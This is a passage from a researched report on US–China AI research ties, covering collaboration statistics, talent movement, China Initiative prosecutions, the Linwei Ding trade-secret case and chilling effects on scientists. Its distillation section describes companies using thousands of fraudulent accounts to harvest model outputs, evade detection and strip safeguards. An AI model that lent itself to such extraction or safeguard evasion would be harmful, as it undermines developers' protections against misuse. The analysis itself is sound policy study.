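International collaborations don't always have more impact than domestic ones. AlShebli and colleagues cite a study by Kwiek of six broad fields, which found the reverse for both the US and China. Joint AI papers are good on average, so banning them would remove some of both countries' better work. But it is unclear how much of that work would have been just as good without the partner.

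### Why the number can rise while the share falls

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (January 2026) found that 141 of the 5,290 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number rose by 5%, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. That is about 17 fewer joint papers than if the share had stayed the same, a difference that could easily be chance in a single year, so the count is better evidence that collaboration continues than that it is growing or shrinking.

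In longer records, the turning point comes around 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2025, and describe a peak in collaboration between 2017 and 2021, followed by a split into separate groups of countries. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Marina Zhang dates the peak of the US–China partnership in AI to 2019 and says the share of joint papers has been falling in recent years. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also finds a 2019 peak across 74 important technologies.

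Databases differ on whether the number of joint US–China AI papers fell straight after 2019. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% in 2021, while joint papers in all fields fell by 5%. Stanford HAI reported a slight fall from 2019, but some papers may not yet have reached its database. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint US–China papers. The number of joint AI papers therefore seems to have levelled off around 2020 rather than collapsed, while AI research as a whole kept growing.

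When one country's research grows much faster than the other's, different measures of the same partnership can move in opposite directions. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American papers | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese papers | 25 | 400 |
| Joint papers, included in both totals | 10 | 20 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 10% | 20% |
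| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 40% | 5% |
| Joint papers ÷ √(American papers × Chinese papers) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The number of joint papers doubles. American science becomes more dependent on Chinese partners, while Chinese science becomes much less dependent on American ones. The measure in the last row falls by half. It is a simplified version of ASPI's "collaboration intensity", which adjusts for the size of both countries' research.

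China's actual growth has been large enough to produce this effect. ASPI finds that its share of world research in the 74 technologies rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%. The intensity of US–China collaboration is falling back towards its 2005 level. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) uses another adjusted measure, joint papers as a share of all papers with an author in either country. It finds that, across all sciences, the two countries grew rapidly closer for decades and then began to separate.

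*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) adjusts for size in a different way, and uses France's partners to show why the adjustment is needed. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, and Tunisian researchers wrote 52. But the 52 papers made up 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5% of Italy's.

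One study compares the real number of joint papers between two countries with the number in random versions of the world's collaboration network, in which each country keeps, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers. Between 2000 and 2021 joint US–China papers increased, but by less than the random networks predicted, and the gap widened. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. By 2017–2021 the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but the two had no such tie with each other.

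Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are holding back from working together, but their own results suggest a less political explanation. Researchers in a large country may have less need to look abroad for partners. The gap began to grow in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, and most of the largest producers of AI research have been drifting apart in the same way. Britain, Germany, France and Italy are hardly rivals, yet they have strong ties with smaller neighbours but not with one another.

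Some of the decline in joint papers may also come from fewer researchers listing employers in both countries. According to Scientific American, the number who did so fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. If a professor in Ohio gives up a second post in Shanghai, her papers may stop counting as joint, even if she still works with the same people.

According to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), China is the strongest collaborator of AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. But China relies on American partners less than it did. In the technologies ASPI tracks, American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in just over a quarter.

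### Who moves and who stays

Many joint papers depend on people who have worked in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues compared scientists who had published AI papers in one country and then moved to the other with similar scientists who had not moved. Among scientists in China, those who had moved from the United States wrote 54% of their later papers with colleagues in the United States, compared with 3% for the rest. Among scientists in the United States, those who had moved from China wrote 42% of their later papers with colleagues in China, compared with 1.5% for the rest.

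These ties can last a long time. Ten years after moving from China to the United States, scientists were writing a slightly larger share of their papers with colleagues in China than when they arrived. For those who moved to China, the share written with colleagues in the United States fell. Fewer moves today could mean fewer joint papers well into the 2030s. Judging by their names, at least 96% of the movers in each direction had Asian ancestry, so a policy that makes Chinese scientists feel unwelcome would affect nearly everyone who moves between the two countries.

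Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, which is still high.

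The ten who went to China included two company founders and five professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is a larger study of where top researchers work now. It covers 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total, according to Infocom. The table compares them with authors from 2022.

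| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of that group working in China | 57% | 69% |

Both Carnegie studies use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for where they come from. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California would count as American.

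China's share of the workforce grew because Chinese graduates made up a larger share of the conference's authors and more of them stayed in China. The share of authors who had taken their first degree in China and still worked there rose from 26% in 2022 (46% × 57%) to 39% in 2025 (57% × 69%). If the proportion staying had not changed, it would still have reached 32%, so each change accounts for about half of the increase.

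The United States' share of NeurIPS authors fell, but its number of authors may not have, because the conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Chinese graduates' share of the American AI workforce rose by four percentage points.

The size of China's lead is less certain than the trend. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that the earlier figures come from 867 authors of randomly chosen papers and have a 7% margin of error. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the newer study used only people whose full careers it could trace, mostly from what they had reported about themselves on the conference's submission site. These people may not be typical.

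In a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, The Economist found that 51% of authors had first degrees from China, six points below Carnegie's figure. If 51% is right and 69% of those authors stayed in China, about 36% of all authors would work there, and China and the United States would be roughly level.

The two Carnegie studies are consistent. One followed people already in the United States, most of whom stayed, while the other also covers younger researchers, many of whom never left China. Ma and Yang attribute the number who remained in China to better jobs there and stricter American visa rules. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

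Recent policy has probably not had its full effect yet. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* points out that many NeurIPS 2025 authors decided where to study years before the latest visa restrictions and research funding cuts.

### Which country gains more

The United States gains far more than China from where researchers choose to work. In Carnegie's sample, 2,145 more researchers worked in the United States than had earned their first degree there, while China had 1,729 fewer. About two-thirds of the researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree abroad, so other countries had paid for much of their education. For every American graduate working in China, 30 Chinese graduates worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

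How much these people add is harder to measure. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) reviews studies of scientists who move. In American chemistry departments, Chinese doctoral students published 22% to 44% more than American students, probably in part because only the strongest applicants got in. Another study found that an extra foreign doctoral student raised a department's output by about as much as an extra American one. How much the United States loses when Chinese students stay away therefore depends on whether its universities can find equally good students elsewhere.

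China gains from researchers who return. Its Young Thousand Talents programme offered early-career scientists money to move to China. One study found that those who went became more productive than similar scientists who stayed abroad, apparently because they got more funding and larger teams. A second study found that an early drop in output cancelled out the later gains. The returnees' arrival benefited colleagues at lower-ranked Chinese universities, but not those at elite universities.

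Researchers who choose to move may differ from those who don't. A study of the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships, which pay scientists to work in another country, addressed this unusually well. It compared applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, who should have been about equally good. On average, the winners published no more papers than the losers, and their papers had no more impact, although winners who went outside Europe did become more productive. The benefits of international work can therefore be smaller than they look, which is a reason for caution about the citation advantage of joint AI papers too.

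AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose than China if joint AI research stops. American researchers' work with Chinese colleagues was cited more than their work with partners from any other country in the study. Chinese researchers' papers with Americans had less impact than their papers with colleagues in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada.

AlShebli and colleagues say that this possibility needs more research. China Daily presents it as settled and says that discouraging collaboration penalises the United States more. It also lists France among the partners that rank above the United States for China, but the study does not.

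How much a country would lose without a partner depends on the number of joint papers as well as the average gain per paper. Suppose China writes 1,000 papers with Americans that each receive 3 extra citations, and 100 with Australians that each receive 5. The Australian papers gain more on average, but China would lose 3,000 citations without the American papers and only 500 without the Australian ones. China has other good partners, though, and could replace some of the American work with theirs, as in Snidal's argument about relative gains.

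### Research that companies keep secret

All these studies count only people who publish. A researcher who joins a secretive company such as OpenAI or Anthropic may disappear from the conference records. Suppose 400 leading researchers work in the United States and 350 in China, but 100 in the United States and 10 in China can't publish. A study of papers would find 300 in the United States and 340 in China, and would wrongly put China ahead.

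Nobody knows how large this error is. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 now work for companies. Google was the leading institution for AI talent in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but Google's researchers may have published less because of company policy. The error could also go the other way after the dispute over NeurIPS 2026. Some Chinese scientists decided not to submit papers that year, so a fall in Chinese authors at the conference would not mean China had fewer good researchers.

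Publications are a poor measure of military and commercial gains as well. A paper with 20 citations can be more useful for building a weapon or a product than one with 2,000. AlShebli and colleagues' data also lack papers in Chinese and end in 2021, before today's large language models appeared.

### How each position reads the figures

The decline in joint papers can't show whether dangerous research has stopped, because the total counts a paper on water treatment the same as one on missile guidance. People who want to restrict exchange can still treat the decline as a success, and ASPI concludes that policies to stop China from exploiting research in democratic countries "are having an effect". But ASPI also warns that democracies could lose their ability to steer the development of technology, and it wants them to rebuild ties through trusted networks.

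Defenders of exchange can point to the high citation counts of joint papers, as long as they don't assume that collaboration caused all of the difference from other papers. Simon and Wagner also say that joint papers are among the most cited, and they worry about the United States losing access to leading research. Their figures on which subjects had grown or shrunk are more useful than any total for deciding where to cooperate.

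The figures on where researchers work suggest that even people who see the contest as zero-sum, and care only about the American lead, should want China's best researchers to move to the United States and stay. Suppose 100 researchers who would each have been worth 1 unit to China move to the United States. If 87 stay and are worth 1 unit each, the United States gains 87 units. If ten return to China, each worth 3 units because of their American training, China has 30 units instead of 100, a loss of 70. The American lead grows by 157 units.

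The returnees would have to be worth nearly 19 units each, on average, before the lead began to shrink. A founder as successful as Yang might account for much of that total on his own. But Yang had already studied at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, and he might have built a strong company without his American doctorate.

Someone who wants to keep Chinese researchers out could reply that those who stay in the United States also help China by continuing to work with colleagues there. Much of that help comes through joint papers, which Americans can read too. The United States would benefit less if many of the 87 also passed on trade secrets.

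## How much has been stolen, and what do the accusations cover?

American officials and companies use the word "theft" for at least five different things. An engineer may copy an employer's secret files. A professor may leave a Chinese post off a grant application. A company may train its AI on a rival's outputs after agreeing not to. It may also use a method from a published paper, or work out for itself something a rival has kept secret.

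| What happened | American law | Proof so far |
|---|---|---|
| Taking trade secrets | A crime with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | Guilty pleas and jury verdicts |
| Hiding foreign ties | Laws against fraud and false statements, plus the funder's own rules | Some convictions, many failed cases |
| Distillation against a service's terms | Mainly contract law | Companies' accounts of their own records |
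| Copying published work | Lawful within the limits of patents, copyright and licences | Usually open, since papers cite what they use |
| Independent reinvention | Not trade-secret theft, though a patent may still block the product | Rarely clear from outside |

A sudden Chinese advance is weak evidence of theft, because rivals can catch up quickly without breaking any law. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly matched it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it.

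### The record of the China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and intellectual property theft carried out for China. The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so the totals vary. MIT Technology Review found 77 cases, while Bloomberg News analysed the 50 indictments on the department's web page in December 2021.

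Of those 50, 38% accused academics of fraud for not disclosing ties to Chinese institutions. Nobody had found that any of these academics spied for China, and prosecutors had dropped nearly half the cases. About a fifth of the 50 concerned illegal exports or sanctions breaches. Another fifth concerned economic espionage, and most of those were still unresolved. Only three indictments alleged that anyone had passed secrets to Chinese agents.

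MIT Technology Review counted 23 cases about research integrity, such as disclosure, but only 13 were on the Justice Department's web page for the China Initiative. The department had removed seven that ended in dismissal or acquittal. It had also listed a turtle-smuggling ring, apparently by mistake. Two days after the magazine sent questions, officials heavily revised the page.

Another tally covers 28 prosecutions, eight of which ended in convictions or guilty pleas. Four of those eight defendants were professors of Chinese descent, none of whom was convicted of espionage or theft. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of making false statements and filing false tax returns. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. MIT's president said the contract at the centre of the case was between MIT itself and a Chinese university.

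Disclosure rules exist because an agency that funds a scientist needs to know who else is paying for the same work. But a scientist can fail to report a job without giving away any secrets. Of the 77 cases, 19 involved scientists suspected of joining the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese programme that recruits researchers from abroad. Prosecutors accused 14 of these scientists of hiding Chinese affiliations but did not accuse any of the 14 of transferring American intellectual property.

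The initiative also included serious espionage cases. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said disclosure cases were so numerous because espionage takes longer to investigate. That may explain why there were few espionage convictions by 2021, but not why so many disclosure cases collapsed.

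The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen cited a perception that it unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal. He said the department would keep pursuing existing cases and would respond to threats from the Chinese government in other ways. In January 2026 members of the House of Representatives abandoned a proposal to revive the programme.

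### The acquittal of Anming Hu

Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, was the first China Initiative defendant to stand trial. In 2018 FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku received a tip that Hu might be a spy. Sadiku later couldn't remember where the tip came from. He searched for Hu on Google and used its translation software to read what he found in Chinese, including a 2012 award to teach in Beijing for 20 hours a year. He then opened an economic espionage case.

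Hu told Sadiku that he was not a spy and refused a request to spy for the United States. Agents then followed Hu and his son, a first-year student, for 21 months and found no evidence of espionage.

Prosecutors instead charged Hu with fraud and false statements over a NASA grant. A 2011 law bars NASA from funding work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and the indictment said Hu had hidden his ties to Beijing University of Technology. But Hu had told his own university about those ties. One of its grant administrators had assured him by email that the restriction did not apply to faculty. NASA's view that the law covered Chinese universities appeared in an internal circular, not in its published grants manual.

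The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021. The government announced a second trial, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu of every charge. He ruled that no rational jury could find that Hu had schemed to defraud NASA. One of the agency's investigators had testified that he had no evidence that Hu had taken grant money to China.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was from Google, where Linwei Ding became a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to his personal cloud account. They included designs for Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one computer. During this time, a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was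 in China so he would seem to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the others (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

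Judge Chhabria had ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported, so prosecutors did not have to show that Ding worked for the Chinese government. But they did have to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit that government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding promised in his application to a Shanghai talent programme that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power, according to the Justice Department, but he applied only in late 2023, months after he had copied the files.

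On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The usual range was zero to six months, which he thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At the hearing, he called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). But in his August ruling, he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

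The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme called MiraclePlus that it said had funded the company, and on three related firms. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

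### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Three Google researchers introduced it in 2015, according to Quanta Magazine. Suppose a large "teacher" model is given a photograph and assigns a probability of 80% to a dog, 19% to a wolf and 1% to a car. A small "student" model trained to match all three numbers also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cars, which it would not learn from the label "dog" alone.

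Companies that sell access to language models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so a competitor has to use the text the models produce. The competitor sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, keeps the best answers and trains the student to produce them. It can also have the teacher write out the reasoning behind an answer, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

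Developers openly distil their own models and open-weight ones. Toner (2026), a specialist in AI policy, told a Senate committee that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Epoch AI, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84%. On difficult science questions, the smaller version scored 34%, compared with R1's 72%.

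The dispute is about distilling a model when its owner forbids it. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms also exclude customers in China, so a Chinese developer can use Claude only through an intermediary or a false account.

### What the Americans allege

Microsoft and OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed accusation a year later. It says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

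Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also describes a pattern of tens of thousands of variations on one question, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts. An ordinary customer might switch to a better model but would not send requests in this way.

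In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving 25,000 accounts, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

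Three American security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). It describes distillation as the core of their strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

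Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek had released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

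On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and had traced a central group of them to people connected with Moonshot. Anonymous sources then claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK). Nobody has published server logs or training data that would let outsiders check this claim.

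Chinese companies have very likely trained on the outputs of American models on a large scale. Two competing American companies describe similar networks of accounts, and Anthropic's description is specific enough that inventing it would have been risky. But both American companies benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals. An independent auditor with access to the logs could settle much of the argument about scale.

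### What the Chinese side answers

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies.

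The ministry also accuses the Americans of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (The News International, *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) does report that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But a company that publishes its model's parameters under a permissive licence has agreed to this use, whereas Anthropic has not agreed to sell to MiniMax.

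A better example of a double standard is American. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics and makers of open models used to worry about breaking the same terms of service. No AI company took action against any of the smaller developers, and by late 2024 they had mostly stopped worrying. However, no one has alleged that they created thousands of false accounts.

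### How much distillation adds to Chinese models

Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of its training, so the estimated amount is enough to improve a model meaningfully. But he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in what Chinese models can do.

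He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At the same length per exchange, they would contain about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, so a small collection might still matter if the developer chose the questions well.

Distillation also can't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models. He says distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and the large improvements come from the reinforcement learning that follows. He suspects Chinese companies distil mainly because it is cheaper than paying human experts to write examples, which they could do instead.

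Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival, and distillation triples what the rival gets from its own, the effective gap falls from 10 times to about 3.3 times. That is a large benefit, but the rival still needs good engineers and plenty of chips. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, partly because the savings vary greatly from one test to another.

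These estimates don't support the American agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Better evidence may come in 2027. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters as much as the agencies think, Chinese models should fall further behind as other companies adopt similar defences. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

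Even a modest contribution could matter for security. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop biological weapons or attack computers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers from the Chinese army and defence industry have published work on distilling American models' reasoning and on avoiding detection. It also reports that Chinese institutions have used or proposed using distilled models for surveillance, military operations and cyber operations.

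### What theft costs

California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures* reports that the FBI has put the cost of economic espionage to the American economy at "hundreds of billions of dollars" a year. In 2017, a private commission on intellectual property gave an estimate of $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The commission did not add up known thefts, and most of its total came from assuming that trade-secret theft costs 1% to 3% of national income. The total also included counterfeit goods and pirated software, and it was not limited to China.

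Even a single theft is hard to price. Google still has the designs that Ding copied, so its loss is whatever advantage it gives up to competitors who use them. The amount a company spent developing a secret is a poor guide to that loss. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a secret process and a rival steals it. The company may lose nothing if the rival never gets the process to work, or $1 billion if the rival uses it to take over the market.

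Courts have ordered much smaller payments. Ding has to pay more than $189,000. In a separate case, Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret after transferring more than 3,600 files from a company that developed technology for detecting missile launches. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the Justice Department. These sums depend on what the law allows and what prosecutors can prove, so they don't measure what a working missile-detection system would be worth to the Chinese army.

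No reliable figure exists for China's total gains from stolen AI technology or for American losses. Court records prove that some people have stolen valuable secrets, but they can neither support nor rule out an estimate in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The thefts nobody finds

People who worry about espionage argue that the known cases are a minimum, since a successful theft goes unnoticed. Ding was clumsy, but he still copied files from one of the world's most capable technology companies for almost a year. A professional working for an intelligence service would be harder to catch. Companies that discover a theft may also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers.

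Nobody knows what share of thefts investigators discover, so confirmed cases don't reveal the total. Suppose courts have confirmed 20 thefts. The true number is 40 if investigators discover half of all thefts, and 1,000 if they discover one in fifty. The number may not matter much, because one stolen copy of a leading AI model could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary trade secrets.

Prosecutors also have trouble reaching organisations in China. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The government can act on evidence that it never presents in court. The State Department blamed Chinese organisations for more than a dozen thefts that helped the defence industry, in an announcement reproduced in STL.News' *US Imposes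 New Sanctions on China Actors*. Intelligence agencies may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but the public can't judge how strong it is.

This is a sound argument for taking espionage more seriously than the number of convictions suggests. But it applies only to real thefts, and an accusation or investigation doesn't prove that a theft took place. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every ten hours. That is nearly 900 a year, but some such cases end as Hu's did, with no espionage found.

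Undetected theft also gives a government no basis for choosing which kind of exchange to restrict. Ding took files from his employer, and the alleged distillers used online accounts, so a ban on joint university research would have stopped neither. Closer monitoring of large file transfers might have caught Ding sooner. A spy could also work in a university laboratory, where the most useful secrets might be unpublished results or a partner company's designs. Controlling access to those would protect them from a thief of any nationality, including one with no declared tie to China.

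## What did investigations and suspicion do to research?

Most American scientists who work with China have never been investigated, but many know of a case like Anming Hu's. Some may have dropped a joint project, changed topic or left the country to avoid similar trouble. Withdrawing from lawful activity out of fear, without a formal ban, is called a chilling effect.

Because nobody records the projects that scientists decide not to start, economists have looked for the effects of investigations and suspicion in CVs, grants and publications. They compare scientists who had reason to worry with similar scientists who didn't.

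### Comparing two changes

It isn't enough to check whether worried scientists published less than before, because output changes for many reasons. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Papers per year from ten American scientists | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
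|---|---|---|---|
| With co-authors in China | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| With co-authors in other foreign countries | 50 | 55 | +5 |

If the first group's output had grown as much as the second's, the group would have published 65 papers. It published 61, so the estimated effect is 61 − 65 = −4. The estimate can therefore be negative even when a group's output grew.

The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The second group must also be unaffected. If an agency takes $10 million in grants from the first group and gives it to the second, the gap between them changes by $20 million, although the first group lost only $10 million and science as a whole lost no money.

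### Fewer students came, and fewer stayed

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024; working paper revised in 2025) used the online CVs of 129,223 people around the world who began doctorates in science, engineering or medicine between 2008 and 2019. It compared students with Chinese names to everyone else, before and after 2016, when hostile talk about China increased during the American presidential campaign. It also accounted for the country where each student had previously studied.

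After 2016, students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, relative to other students. Flynn and colleagues describe this as a 15% fall, because about 24% of students in the sample enrolled there. Among students from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. More students with Chinese names went to other English-speaking countries instead.

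Those who did study in the United States became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job there, a drop equal to about 4% of the average for all graduates.

Flynn and colleagues used a site where people choose whether to post a CV, and those who do tend to publish more than other researchers. The figures therefore reflect the choices of future scientists better than the choices of Chinese students in general.

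### What happened to scientists already in the United States

Flynn and colleagues also followed 45,177 researchers with Chinese names at American institutions and 228,139 similar researchers with other names. After 2016, the first group's output fell by 8% relative to the second group's, or by 11% counting only papers in American journals. Researchers with Chinese names also became 10% more likely to stop publishing. For example, if 100 out of every 1,000 would have stopped anyway, about 110 did.

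*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) grouped scientists by their past collaborators instead of by name. It studied what happened after August 2018, when the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China.

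The study compared 35,140 heads of American laboratories who had written a paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all worked in other countries. After 2018, the first group published about 2% fewer medical and life-science papers relative to the second. Citations to all their work fell by about 10%.

The 214 scientists under investigation equal less than 1% of the first group, too few to explain a fall of this size. Scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than those at other universities. The investigations seem to have affected many people who were never investigated.

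Citations may have fallen because the quality of the research fell or because other scientists became reluctant to cite people with links to China. Jia and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

The study's interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the damage happened. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one had almost closed the laboratory. Others still had their grants but thought any mistake in reporting a Chinese partner could now get them into serious trouble, so they felt they had to choose between federal money and the partner. Several had depended on laboratories or equipment in China, and many had found good graduate students through Chinese colleagues. Twelve people can't show how common any of this was, but their accounts give plausible reasons for the fall in citations.

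### Lost grants and new topics

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the grants of 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to those of 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. Everyone in the sample had led or co-led at least one grant.

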